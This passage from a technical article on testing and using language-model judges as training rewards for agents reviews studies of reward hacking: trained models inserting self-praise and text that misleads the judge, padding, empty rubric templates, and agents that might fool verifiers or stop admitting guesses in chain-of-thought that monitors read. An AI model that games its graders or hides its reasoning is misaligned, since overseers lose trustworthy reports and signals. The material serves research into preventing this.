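| 23.2% (GPT-4.1) | 76.8% | 87.7% | 0.67 | 71% |
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 50.0% | 85.0% | 0.70 | 89% |

Nearly nine in ten of the judge's flags are right when it is tested on equal numbers of clean and lucky runs, but only about half are right in use. That share falls further if training makes lucky passes rarer, even if the judge doesn't change. Suppose 10.7% of passes are lucky and the judge catches 80% of them. For 90% of its flags to be right, it can wrongly flag only about 1% of the other passes.

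An agreement rate that covers only one kind of verdict can also mislead. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, a Scale AI study of agents that do office work, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) converted parts of their rubrics into programs. They report that the programs agreed with their judge on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed. A judge that wrongly failed many items could get the same rate.

Testing a judge also takes more work when faults are rare. A random sample of 100 passes would include about 11 lucky ones. If the judge catches 9 of the 11, the 95% confidence interval for its true catch rate runs from about 52% to 95%. People would have to read about 470 passes to find 50 lucky ones.

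It takes less work to rate equal numbers of flagged and unflagged runs, then weight the results. Suppose the judge flags 175 of 1,000 passes, and people read 75 flagged runs and 75 unflagged ones. They find 37 lucky runs among the flagged and 2 among the unflagged. Scaled up, that is about 86 lucky runs that the judge caught and 22 that it missed, for a catch rate of 80%. This estimate depends heavily on the number of lucky runs found in the unflagged sample. If people had found one instead of two, the catch rate would be 89%, and if they had found four, it would be 66%, so the raters should read more of the unflagged runs if they can.

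*Back to Basics* (2026) used a related design to audit a language-model judge and a set of programmed verifiers, both of which graded web agents. It sampled 120 of the 3,759 runs for a person to label, favouring those on which the two graders disagreed. The labeller saw neither grader's verdict.

### Seven checks and what they detect

| Check | What the trainer does | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
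| Human agreement | Compares the judge's scores with people's ratings of passing runs | A judge that measures something other than quality |
| Repeated scoring | Has the judge score the same run several times | Random variation |
| Swapped order | Reverses the order of two runs, or shuffles the criteria | A preference for one position |
| Reworded or shortened logs | Rewrites the agent's messages or trims the output, but keeps the actions | Scores that depend on style or length, or on evidence lost in trimming |
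| Planted flaws | Adds a known fault to a good run | Faults that the judge overlooks or barely penalizes |
| Second judge | Scores the same runs with a model from another family | Quirks of one model family |
| Calibration | Compares scores with how often people call the runs clean | Scores that overstate or understate quality |

Checking whether a judge's scores stay the same under repetition, changes in order and changes in wording can rule a judge out, but it can't show that the judge measures quality. A judge that gave every run a score of 0.8 would pass all three checks perfectly.

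People's ratings are an imperfect standard too. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, had at least two people rate each of 106 runs by a web agent. Agreement between raters (kappa) was 0.53–0.57 on whether the agent had succeeded, but only 0.36–0.45 on how well it had worked. A kappa of 0.4 between a judge and a rater may be about as good as the task allows, and a trainer needs at least two raters per run to check this against how well people agree.

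The raters should also not see the judge's verdict. Rosset and colleagues had raters assess each run before and after seeing the judge's output, and the kappa between judge and raters on success rose from 0.39 to 0.63. The raters changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, after the judge pointed out a problem they had missed. Many of these changes were probably corrections, but agreement would also rise if the judge's mistakes persuaded the raters.

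Labels also depend on the labeling instructions. AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 web-agent runs labeled by experts. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the experts had labeled successful and rejected 8 under their own definition of success.

Scoring the same work repeatedly shows how large a difference between scores must be to exceed the judge's noise. Shi and colleagues gave their judge three identical copies of one piece of work, and it returned 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. If these were the scores of a group in which every run passed, and GRPO divided by the standard deviation, the three identical runs would get advantages of −1.36, +0.34 and +1.02. Averaging repeated scores reduces this error, and averaging four halves it if their errors are independent.

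Order matters most when the judge reads two runs together, but it can also affect grading with a rubric. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared assessing rubric criteria one at a time with assessing the whole list at once. A small judge accepted more criteria as met when it assessed the whole list, and the increase was larger for criteria early or midway through the list than for those near the end. A larger judge's assessments changed much less.

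To test whether style affects a judge's scores, a trainer can have another model rewrite the agent's messages in flat language, without claims of success, and leave every command and its output unchanged. If the score drops sharply, the judge was grading the prose. Shortening the log is a different test because it can remove evidence, but it is often unavoidable. *SWE-RM* reports that only 12.5% of its coding runs fit in a context window of 32,000 tokens, while 99.5% fit in 128,000. A trainer who has to shorten logs can score a sample of runs with both the full and shortened logs, then look at the runs whose scores change.

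When evidence is missing, a judge can still give credit for items it cannot check. Shi and colleagues gave their judge a financial memo known to be correct, and it scored the memo only 0.5. The software that prepared the memo had left out the charts, but the judge marked the items about them as correct even though it noted that it could not verify them. Once a vision model processed the charts, the memo scored 0.98. The judge then also caught an error in another memo, where a chart showed a loss as a gain, and scored that memo 0.35. Running a judge on a few answers known to be good is an easy way to find such faults.

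Shi and colleagues also planted flaws, but to test verifier programs rather than a language-model judge. They took 38 tasks whose verifiers gave full marks to the reference answer, then changed the most important number in each document. None of the verifiers failed the altered document, and 25 still gave it full marks. The other 13 caught the error, but it was only one item in a weighted average, so the score fell by at most about 11%.

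A judge's rubric can dilute a serious fault in the same way. In the rubric for the two bug fixes, losing every mark for testing would lower the careful run's score only from 0.95 to 0.80. That may be fair for an agent that ran no tests, but not for one that weakened the existing tests to get a pass. Shi and colleagues recommend using strict pass-or-fail checks for the most important facts alongside the detailed scores.

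Planted flaws are especially useful for passing runs because they produce ranked pairs without human ratings. A trainer can take a clean bug fix and delete the final test from the log, or insert five failed, near-identical edits before the one that worked. The patch stays the same, so both versions pass, and the original should score higher. A judge that can't rank these pairs correctly isn't ready for use. Even if it can, its scores still need to be compared with people's, because real flaws are often subtler than planted ones, and a clumsy edit may leave contradictions in the log that reveal the change.

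Comparing a judge's scores with those of a second judge can show that a score reflects one model's bias. Agreement between judges is weaker evidence that their scores are right, because models from different families can make the same mistakes.

### Judges that approve too much

The best-documented shared mistake is agreement bias, the tendency of judges to approve flawed runs. Andrade and colleagues studied it with about 1,300 runs on the benchmarks VisualWebArena, which uses websites, and OSWorld, which uses desktop software. They corrected errors in the VisualWebArena scripts, then compared each judge's verdicts with the results of the benchmarks' own scripts.

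Self-Grounded Verification, a proposed remedy, prompts the same model twice. It first gives the model only the task and the starting screen and has it describe what a good attempt would involve. It then gives the model the agent's run along with that description and has it return a verdict. The idea is that a model can often describe good work but fails to use this ability when the agent's run is in its prompt.

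| Judge | Failures detected, one step → two steps | Successes accepted, one step → two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% → 51% | 96% → 90% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% → 65% | 96% → 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% → 76% | 94% → 88% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64% → 78% | 90% → 87% |
| GPT-5 | 78% → 87% | 86% → 85% |

GPT-4.1 Mini improved most at detecting failures, by 25 percentage points, and its overall accuracy rose by 14 points. The small losses in the last column come partly from cases like the cheapest product, where the judge had a good reason to object.

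Simpler remedies had little effect. The bias persisted when Andrade and colleagues reworded the labels and shuffled the criteria, and when the judge came from a different model family than the agent. A majority vote over several readings changed the share of failures detected from 47% to 48% on VisualWebArena and from 63% to 62% on OSWorld. Voting makes an error more likely if the judge makes it in most readings. If a judge approves a particular bad run 80% of the time, the majority of five independent readings will approve it 94% of the time.

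The two-step judge's better detection also made its feedback more useful. On VisualWebArena, an agent succeeded 45% of the time without a judge, 46% with feedback from the one-step judge during its attempts, and 54% with feedback from the two-step judge. Because the judges gave feedback at the time of use, these results don't show how either would work as a training reward.

None of these figures comes from passing runs alone. But a judge that approves half of all failures is unlikely to be strict with runs that reached the right result, and it may behave much like the judge that never objects. The two-step method is a promising correction because the judge sets its standard before reading the agent's account. It rejected the unchecked purchase, so it can detect a lucky success, but one example doesn't show how often it does.

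### What published validations have tested

Other validations also focus on whether the agent succeeded. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge that supplies the reward for a phone-operating agent with human labels on 296 runs. Several of the larger comparisons use programmed checks instead of human labels as the reference.

| Work | Sample | Reference | What the judge had to decide | Result |
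|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beechey and colleagues | 147 runs in English, 149 in Chinese | People | Success | 90% and 89% accuracy |
| *Back to Basics* | 3,689 runs | Programmed verifiers | Success | 93.1% agreement, κ = 0.85 |
| Andrade and colleagues | About 1,300 runs | Benchmark scripts | Success | 34–78% of failures detected with one step, in the table above |
| Rosset and colleagues | 140 and 106 runs | People | Success | κ = 0.64 and 0.58 |
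| Rosset and colleagues | The same runs | People | Quality of the work | κ = 0.59 and 0.43 |

Beechey and colleagues tried several prompts and ways of presenting the run and reported the best setup. If they chose it using the same 296 runs, its accuracy on new runs is probably a little lower than reported. Their sample is also too small to test how well the judge assesses the quality of successful runs. The published figures imply that the judge correctly recognized about 120 successes. At the rate AgentLens found, only about 13 of those would be lucky, too few to measure precisely how often the judge catches lucky successes, even if someone had rated them.

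*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model or a fixed rule to score the final answers of an agent that finds and combines software tools. The answer score also gates the reward for planning, so scoring errors affect that reward too. But validating such a judge tests only how well it grades answers.

Rosset and colleagues come closest to an exception, because they had people rate how well the agent worked as well as whether it succeeded. But the ratings include failed runs, so a judge can do well by recognizing obvious failures. Their definition of good work also gives full credit to an agent that did everything right but met a login page it had no password for. The two ratings therefore differ mostly when good work ends in failure. A judge of successful runs has to find the opposite case, in which the agent worked poorly but still succeeded.

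The mathematicians who preferred SCOPE-RL's solutions to those of ordinary GRPO compared only correct solutions, but their comparison tested the trained model, not whether the judge had labelled particular solutions correctly. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) adds BankerVerifierBench, a dataset for testing verifiers that check agents' work, which can include spreadsheets and presentations, against rubrics.

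### Two scorers that picked equally well

How well a judge chooses the best of several runs, the test that Raghavendra and colleagues used for their rubrics, poorly predicts how well it will work as a reward in training. *SWE-RM* compared two early versions of its scorer. When used to choose among several runs, the first raised the agent's success rate by 4.7 percentage points and the second by 4.5. When used as rewards in reinforcement learning, the first produced steady improvement, but training with the second became unstable and collapsed.

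Unlike selection, GRPO depends on every score in the group. In this made-up example, both scorers put the same passing run on top, and the advantage is the score minus the group mean:

| Run | Scorer A | Advantage under A | Scorer B | Advantage under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0.9 | +0.40 | 0.9 | +0.25 |
| Pass | 0.8 | +0.30 | 0.2 | −0.45 |
| Failure | 0.2 | −0.30 | 0.8 | +0.15 |
| Failure | 0.1 | −0.40 | 0.7 | +0.05 |

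Training with scorer B would encourage both failures and discourage one of the passes. The AUROC reflects this fault, at 1 for A and 0.5 for B in this group. The real scorers' AUROCs differed by 0.095.

A correctness gate would stop B from rewarding failed runs, but the same problem can occur among passing runs. A judge that always finds the best of eight passing runs but ranks the other seven at random would look excellent at selection but add mostly noise to training.

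The two scorers also differed in calibration, which is how well a score matches the frequency it is supposed to represent. If a scorer gives 0.9 to 100 runs and only 60 of them succeed, it is overconfident by 0.3. The expected calibration error averages such gaps. The tester sorts the *N* runs into bands by score and calculates

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_b - \text{mean score}_b\bigr|$$

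where *n*_b is the number of runs in band *b*. The first scorer's error was about a third of the second's. For a judge of passing runs, the share that people call clean would replace the success rate.

GRPO subtracts the group mean, so adding 0.1 to every score has no effect, but uneven errors do matter. Suppose a judge correctly gives clean passes 0.9 but gives lucky passes 0.7 when they deserve 0.2. The gap between them shrinks from 0.7 to 0.2, and a veto on scores below 0.5 would let all the lucky passes through.

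In *SWE-RM*'s tests on other benchmarks, an agent trained with a poorly calibrated scorer solved 15.0% of Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 31.3% for one trained with the final SWE-RM scorer and 30.0% for one trained on test results. On SWE-bench Live, the figures were 12.0%, 20.4% and 20.0%. The poorly calibrated scorer was about as good as the final one at picking the best run, but it also had a lower AUROC. The experiment can't show whether the poor calibration or the lower AUROC caused the worse results, so it is safest to check both.

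All these figures concern whether a run resolves the issue, so a trainer who wants to grade successes would have to repeat the measurements on passing runs with human ratings.

### Whether better judgments give better training

A more accurate judge may not train a better model. Zhang and colleagues varied how a judge graded answers to medical and scientific questions, then trained two small models with GRPO on the resulting rewards. They also measured the judge's accuracy, but against a consensus of three stronger models rather than people, and they studied written answers rather than agents' runs.

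In one experiment, the judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied answers in all eight set-ups, and training with them produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, ratings produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four set-ups.

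The two accuracy figures aren't fully comparable, because a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong, while a rating one point away from the reference counts as 90% right. The gains from ratings were small, often within the variation between repeated training runs. The final grader, GPT-OSS-120B, belongs to the same family as the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, so it may have had some of the same biases.

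Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings help because they break ties and so give GRPO more to learn from, but another of their results fits this less well. When the stronger judge gave verdicts on medical answers without explaining them, 69.4% of the pairs of answers tied, compared with 34.8% when it explained first. The share of groups with no differences at all was 38.8% without explanations and 6.2% with them. Yet the trained models scored almost the same on both medical tests, at 0.262 and 0.323 without explanations and 0.261 and 0.321 with them. The tie rates come from one training run, but these results suggest that a trainer shouldn't choose a judge by its tie rate, since random numbers would also break ties.

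Assessing all the criteria in one call is cheaper, but it hurt results more consistently. It made the judge less accurate in seven of eight set-ups and gave better results in only six of 16 training comparisons. When one model was trained on science with the small judge, the share of tied pairs rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and the trained model's scores fell from 0.558 to 0.547 on one test and from 0.516 to 0.494 on the other.

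Even with an accurate judge, a trainer therefore still needs to run a short trial of the training itself. The trainer trains one agent with the judge and another on the outcome alone, and people compare the two agents' passing runs. A judge's error rate can also change as the agent learns, so the ratings should include runs from late in training.

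## How training can exploit the judge

A judge can score ordinary runs accurately and still fail as a reward, because training changes which runs it has to score. Each update makes high-scoring behaviour more common, even when the high score was a mistake. Suppose a judge ranks passing runs correctly except that it overrates one showy habit, which appears in 1% of runs before training. A test on those runs would barely reveal the flaw. But if each round of training multiplies the odds of the habit by 1.1, half of all runs will have it after about 48 rounds, and 99% after about 96. The same judge will then misjudge nearly every run. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive, as long as it produces the habit by chance often enough for training to reinforce it.

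A judge's consistent errors are more dangerous than its isolated ones. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) ran 814 training experiments in which small models learned to answer factual questions from memory or decline. When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorized it for that question only, but when a judge was wrong about a whole kind of question, the effect carried over to new questions of that kind. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained with it then refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. The model's overall accuracy and refusal rate didn't reveal the loss. For an agent that fixes bugs, one unfair score should do little harm, but a judge that always marks down unusual fixes could teach the agent to stop attempting them.

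It also matters whether a verifier is too generous or too strict. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained models on small problems about permit-or-forbid rules, where a program can work out exactly which reasons are correct. The models exploited process verifiers that were too generous, while verifiers that were too strict only weakened the training signal. This makes sense, because undeserved credit makes a behaviour more common, which gives the verifier more chances to repeat its mistake. The paper advises trainers to lean towards strictness if they have to choose. But the refusals about former capitals show that strictness does harm when it penalises a whole class of good work. The paper also tested only one family of tasks and no model above 4 billion parameters, and it ran several conditions only once.

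### A controlled study with a stronger judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons before scoring. Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, which scored answers to general user requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. The non-reasoning judges gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges first wrote an analysis, a step they learned by imitating the reference judge's analyses.

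Each small judge then supplied the reward for training small language models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Throughout training, the reference judge scored the models' answers to 1,000 requests set aside for testing.

Most models trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, but their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed this fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The reference scores of models trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

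Despite this apparent success, the model trained from Llama-3.1-8B was no longer doing what users asked. Its answers instead contained self-praise and text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be. Liu and colleagues found this strategy throughout the 100 or so answers they inspected. They had already put warnings about manipulation in the judge's instructions, and more specific warnings didn't help.

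The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with another model's. On creative writing, the Llama model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. On the benchmark's hard prompts it scored 39.1%, but a version trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers scored 86.2%, close to OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%. Models trained from two other starting points did not do as well on the benchmark. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, so these results don't show that the same text would fool every developer's models.

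The study also gives a clear example of how little a static test can reveal. The agreement figures below are on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the reference judge | How the trained models scored with the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Poorly by the end |
| The same, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Poorly by the end |
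| 8 billion, reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | Poorly by the end |
| 8 billion, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Very well, by misleading it |

The second and fourth judges agreed with the reference judge almost equally often, but training with them had opposite results. A likely explanation is that the fourth judge learned the reference judge's weaknesses along with its way of reasoning, so text that fooled one also fooled the other. The last row is arguably the worst of the four outcomes for a trainer, because the score meant to expose the problem went up.

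These were open-ended requests with no automatic check. A correctness gate would have given no reward to answers that didn't do the task, but an agent could still add the same kind of self-praise to a patch that passes its tests.

### Rising rubric scores and falling quality

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Scale AI, found a similar decline with rubrics. The researchers trained models on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o mini to mark each criterion as met or not met. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions from separate benchmarks. The researchers didn't use the stronger judge for the reward because it costs 20 times as much.

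On the medical benchmark, both scores rose at first. At about step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the scientific benchmark, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but added little content. Every late answer to the scientific questions also reached the length limit, so cut-off answers may account for some of that benchmark's fall.

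The stronger judge isn't a perfect measure of quality, and no people rated the answers. Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its scores by a constant amount, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose. The stronger judge's bias could still have grown as the answers changed, but the empty templates suggest that the decline in quality was real.

Their remedy is to leave out a new random part of the rubric at each training step. The judge scores all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A template that satisfies "well organized" then earns credit only when that criterion is included.

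The mathematics shows why this might favour broad improvement. Let *f* be the share of criteria dropped, *w* a criterion's weight, and δ how far an answer's mark on that criterion is above the group's average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout multiplies the average advantage by 1 − *f* and adds a variance of

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads its group by 0.5 on a single criterion with a weight of 4, and another leads by 0.5 on each of four criteria with a weight of 1. With the full rubric, both have an advantage of 2. With half the criteria dropped, both advantages average 1, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first answer and 0.5 for the second. Learning to exploit a single criterion therefore gives a less dependable reward. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

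The table shows the stronger judge's scores. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | No dropout, peak | No dropout, late | 30% dropout, late | 50% dropout, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8 billion, scientific | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, scientific | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
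| 1.7 billion, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, scientific | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the late score in every case but one, where it made no difference. It slowed the decline but did not stop it: with 50% dropout, the largest model still lost 16.4 points from its peak on the scientific questions, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In every row, stopping the ordinary training run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout. The comparison slightly overstates the peak, which is the best of many noisy measurements, but noise can't explain a gap of ten points. Dropout is most useful to someone who can't tell when the score has peaked.

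When several criteria cover nearly the same thing, dropping them independently usually leaves at least one in place (87.5% of the time with three criteria and 50% dropout). Dropping related criteria together improved the results further. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged (27.0% against 28.2% on the medical benchmark), perhaps because the extra weight went to the criteria the model was learning to exploit.

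Dropout suits long rubrics, such as those Agentic Rubrics generates for each bug, which have about 20 criteria. Dropout always keeps at least three criteria, so it could drop only one from a rubric of four.

### Closing one shortcut can open another

Penalizing an exploit can go wrong, as *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) shows for question answering from documents. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a reward for faithfulness to the documents it was given. The documents usually support sentences copied from them, so copying is an easy way to earn this reward. The reward rose to 98.9, close to its ceiling, while the share of copied text nearly doubled within the first half of training. Answers shrank from 74 words to 14, and the share that exactly matched the correct answer fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

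A penalty for copying reduced copying, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, and 67.4% of its output was vacuous. A penalty for drifting from the original model held the rate of copying at its starting level, but the answers became shorter and emptier, and the model refused more often.

GRPO made the problem harder to fix because it gives every sentence in a response the same credit. Among the sentences that training affected, it reinforced 72.0% of the copied ones and 75.5% of the properly grounded ones, so the reward could do little to make the model prefer grounded sentences.

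### What a software agent might learn

None of these experiments trained a software agent, so some of the most obvious risks for one remain conjecture.

| Behaviour | Why it could raise the score | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident accounts of its own work | The judge takes a claim as proof | Documented in written answers; conjecture for bug fixes |
| Imitation of the rubric | The run has the form that a criterion asks for | Documented as empty templates; repeating the rubric's wording is conjecture |
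| Padding | The judge associates length with care | Documented in written answers; conjecture for bug fixes |
| Tests run for show | A criterion gives credit for testing | Conjecture |
| Avoidance of useful exploration | A criterion penalizes searches that find nothing | Conjecture; the refusals about former capitals are the nearest evidence |

The evidence on padding comes from *QUBRIC* (2026), which trained models with several judges. A Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer answers, and after training with it, more of the model's answers reached the length limit.

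Tests that an agent runs only for show would be hard to spot in a log, because the commands look the same as in careful work. Rerunning a new test on the unfixed code would catch some of them.

A loss of exploration would be even harder to notice, because the agent's runs would look tidier. Suppose an extra search lowers the process score of a passing run from 0.90 to 0.85 and turns a failure into a pass in one run out of 30. If the reward is the process score multiplied by the verifier's result, the extra passes raise the average reward by about 0.03 per run, while the lower process scores reduce it by up to 0.05. Training would therefore discourage the search in an agent that passes most of the time, even though the search helps it solve more tasks.

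### What a correctness gate leaves open

A correctness gate keeps failed runs from outscoring passing ones, but a showy passing run can still outscore a clean one by exploiting the judge. Suppose four runs pass, and the judge gives 0.75 to three clean ones and 0.95 to one that tested nothing important but described its work impressively. Subtracting the mean of 0.80 gives the showy run an advantage of +0.15 and each clean run −0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation would widen this gap.

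The gate also leaves the judge with what are likely the hardest comparisons. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue from a theoretical analysis that over-optimization comes mainly from errors at the top of the scale, where a reward can't reliably distinguish excellent answers from great ones. Most passing runs would probably fall in a similar range.

The gate also fails if the agent can fool the verifier. Suppose honest work passes 45% of the time and gets a process score of 0.90, for an average reward of about 0.41. An exploit that passes 95% of the time earns more than that unless the judge scores it below about 0.43. If the judge detects the exploit and scores it 0.20, honest work earns more, and training no longer favors fooling the verifier. But if the judge accepts the agent's account, the exploit earns more because it passes more often and also gets a high process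 score.

Adding a small reward for correctness is a much weaker safeguard than a gate. *Better Call Reward* (2026) rewarded a legal-reasoning model for surface features of its answers, and the model learned to avoid committing to a conclusion. The share of answers in the required format fell from 90% to 11%. A plain "yes" would have scored about −1.1, while the average score later in training was about 1.0. A correctness bonus would have to exceed roughly 2 for a short correct answer to match that average.

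### Should the judge see the agent's private reasoning?

Before they act, many models write a chain of thought, which the user may never see. It can reveal things the action log can't, such as whether an agent that passed with a one-line edit understood the bug, remembered the published fix or guessed. Reading it would help a judge look for lucky successes.

One objection to grading an agent's reasoning is that the agent can avoid a low score for guessing by no longer admitting the guess, which is easier than no longer guessing. Suppose the judge gives 0.4 to a passing run whose reasoning admits a guess, 0.7 to the same run without the admission, and 0.9 to a reasoned fix. On a bug the agent doesn't understand, it can get only the first two scores, so training pushes it to drop the admission. The judge then loses the evidence that the reasoning was meant to provide, as does anyone who reads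 the reasoning to look for more serious misbehaviour.

OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* calls monitors that read chains of thought a key layer of defence against misbehaving agents. To keep the reasoning informative, the company has a policy of not penalizing misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. It nevertheless found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning in a limited amount of training for some released models. It corrected the affected rewards and reported no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor.

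Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. According to the review, the graders were language models that read transcripts containing the chains of thought and produced scores that influenced the reward. The reviewer mostly agrees with the analysis. This is reassuring about a limited accident, but it is much weaker evidence about a judge that deliberately scores reasoning throughout training, with a criterion that penalizes guessing.

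Other developers have accepted the risk. The judges for vivo's phone agent and for HaPRL read the agent's reasoning. The judges in PAPO and SCOPE-RL do too, but they grade mathematics, where the written steps are part of what a reader wants from the model.

For software agents, it is probably better by default to keep private reasoning away from the judge that sets the reward. The action log already shows repeated near-identical edits, failed searches and missing tests, so the judge mainly loses the ability to tell whether a single edit was a guess or an insight. The trainer can still read the reasoning in a sample of runs to find faults in the rubric or the tests. This puts much less pressure on the agent to hide guessing than basing the reward on its reasoning in every run, though some pressure would return if the trainer kept only the versions of the agent whose reasoning looked free of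 guessing.

### Comparing the safeguards

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* recommends measuring, before training, how often the process verifier would pick the wrong answer from a prepared set of alternatives. In the paper's experiments, this rate predicted whether models would exploit the verifier, while the accuracy of the verifier's rewards did not. One language-model judge passed this audit and proved usable as a reward, though in a single training run. The paper also warns that rewarding a model for mentioning everything relevant encourages padding unless irrelevant material is penalized.

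Once training starts, the reward can't show whether the agent is improving. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) makes this point about its own rubric score, which is bound to rise during training. It therefore uses two other judges to rate the final answers, one of them from a different model family than the training judge. Both saw the correct answer but not the rubric.

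Hiding the rubric from the held-out judge matters as much as changing the model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of three judges from different model families to separate two problems. In the first, the training judge marks criteria as met when stronger judges do not. In the second, the rubric itself is flawed, and even strong judges that use it favour answers that judges without a rubric rate as worse overall. A stronger judge with the same rubric would detect only the first problem.

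A trainer can also use a held-out judge to decide when to stop. The trainer can drop one part of the reward and continue with the rest, as *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) did with a reward for citing authentic statutes. When that reward stayed on throughout, it rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the score on the legal task barely moved, from 0.667 to 0.669. Dropping the reward once it had stopped helping led to a better task score. A trainer could likewise drop a judge's score and return to the verifier's reward alone. HaPRL's two-stage experiment, in which the agent kept improving after the judge was removed, suggests that this can work.

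Early stopping depends on an accurate measure of quality. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the reference judge's score kept rising as the answers became useless, so a trainer who relied on it would have continued training. A person who read a few answers would have seen the problem at once. This is the best argument for human audits during training, which can be small. If 5% of passing runs exploit the judge, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. It also makes sense to audit some of the highest-scoring runs, where an exploit is most likely to appear, and to compare them with runs from early in training. Audits work less well against faults that experts overlook, such as a test that checks the wrong thing.

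Evidence from the environment helps because the agent can't change a log by describing it favourably. *Duopra* (2026), on a voice agent that uses tools while it talks, uses logs to establish which tools ran and with what inputs. The judge must support any credit for a goal with an exact quotation from a recorded observation. The judge also labels invented results and false claims of completion, and fixed rules turn the validated labels into a reward. These checks make it much harder for the agent to get credit for work it didn't do. They don't help when the agent really runs a worthless test, because the log would confirm that the test ran.

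A trainer with a small budget should probably start with evidence from the environment and regular human reading, then add a held-out judge to decide when to stop. Rubric dropout costs almost nothing to add. The held-out checks become less useful each time the trainer uses them to revise the rubric, because revising it until the held-out score rises gradually fits the agent to that judge too. The trainer should therefore leave some human ratings unused until training has finished.
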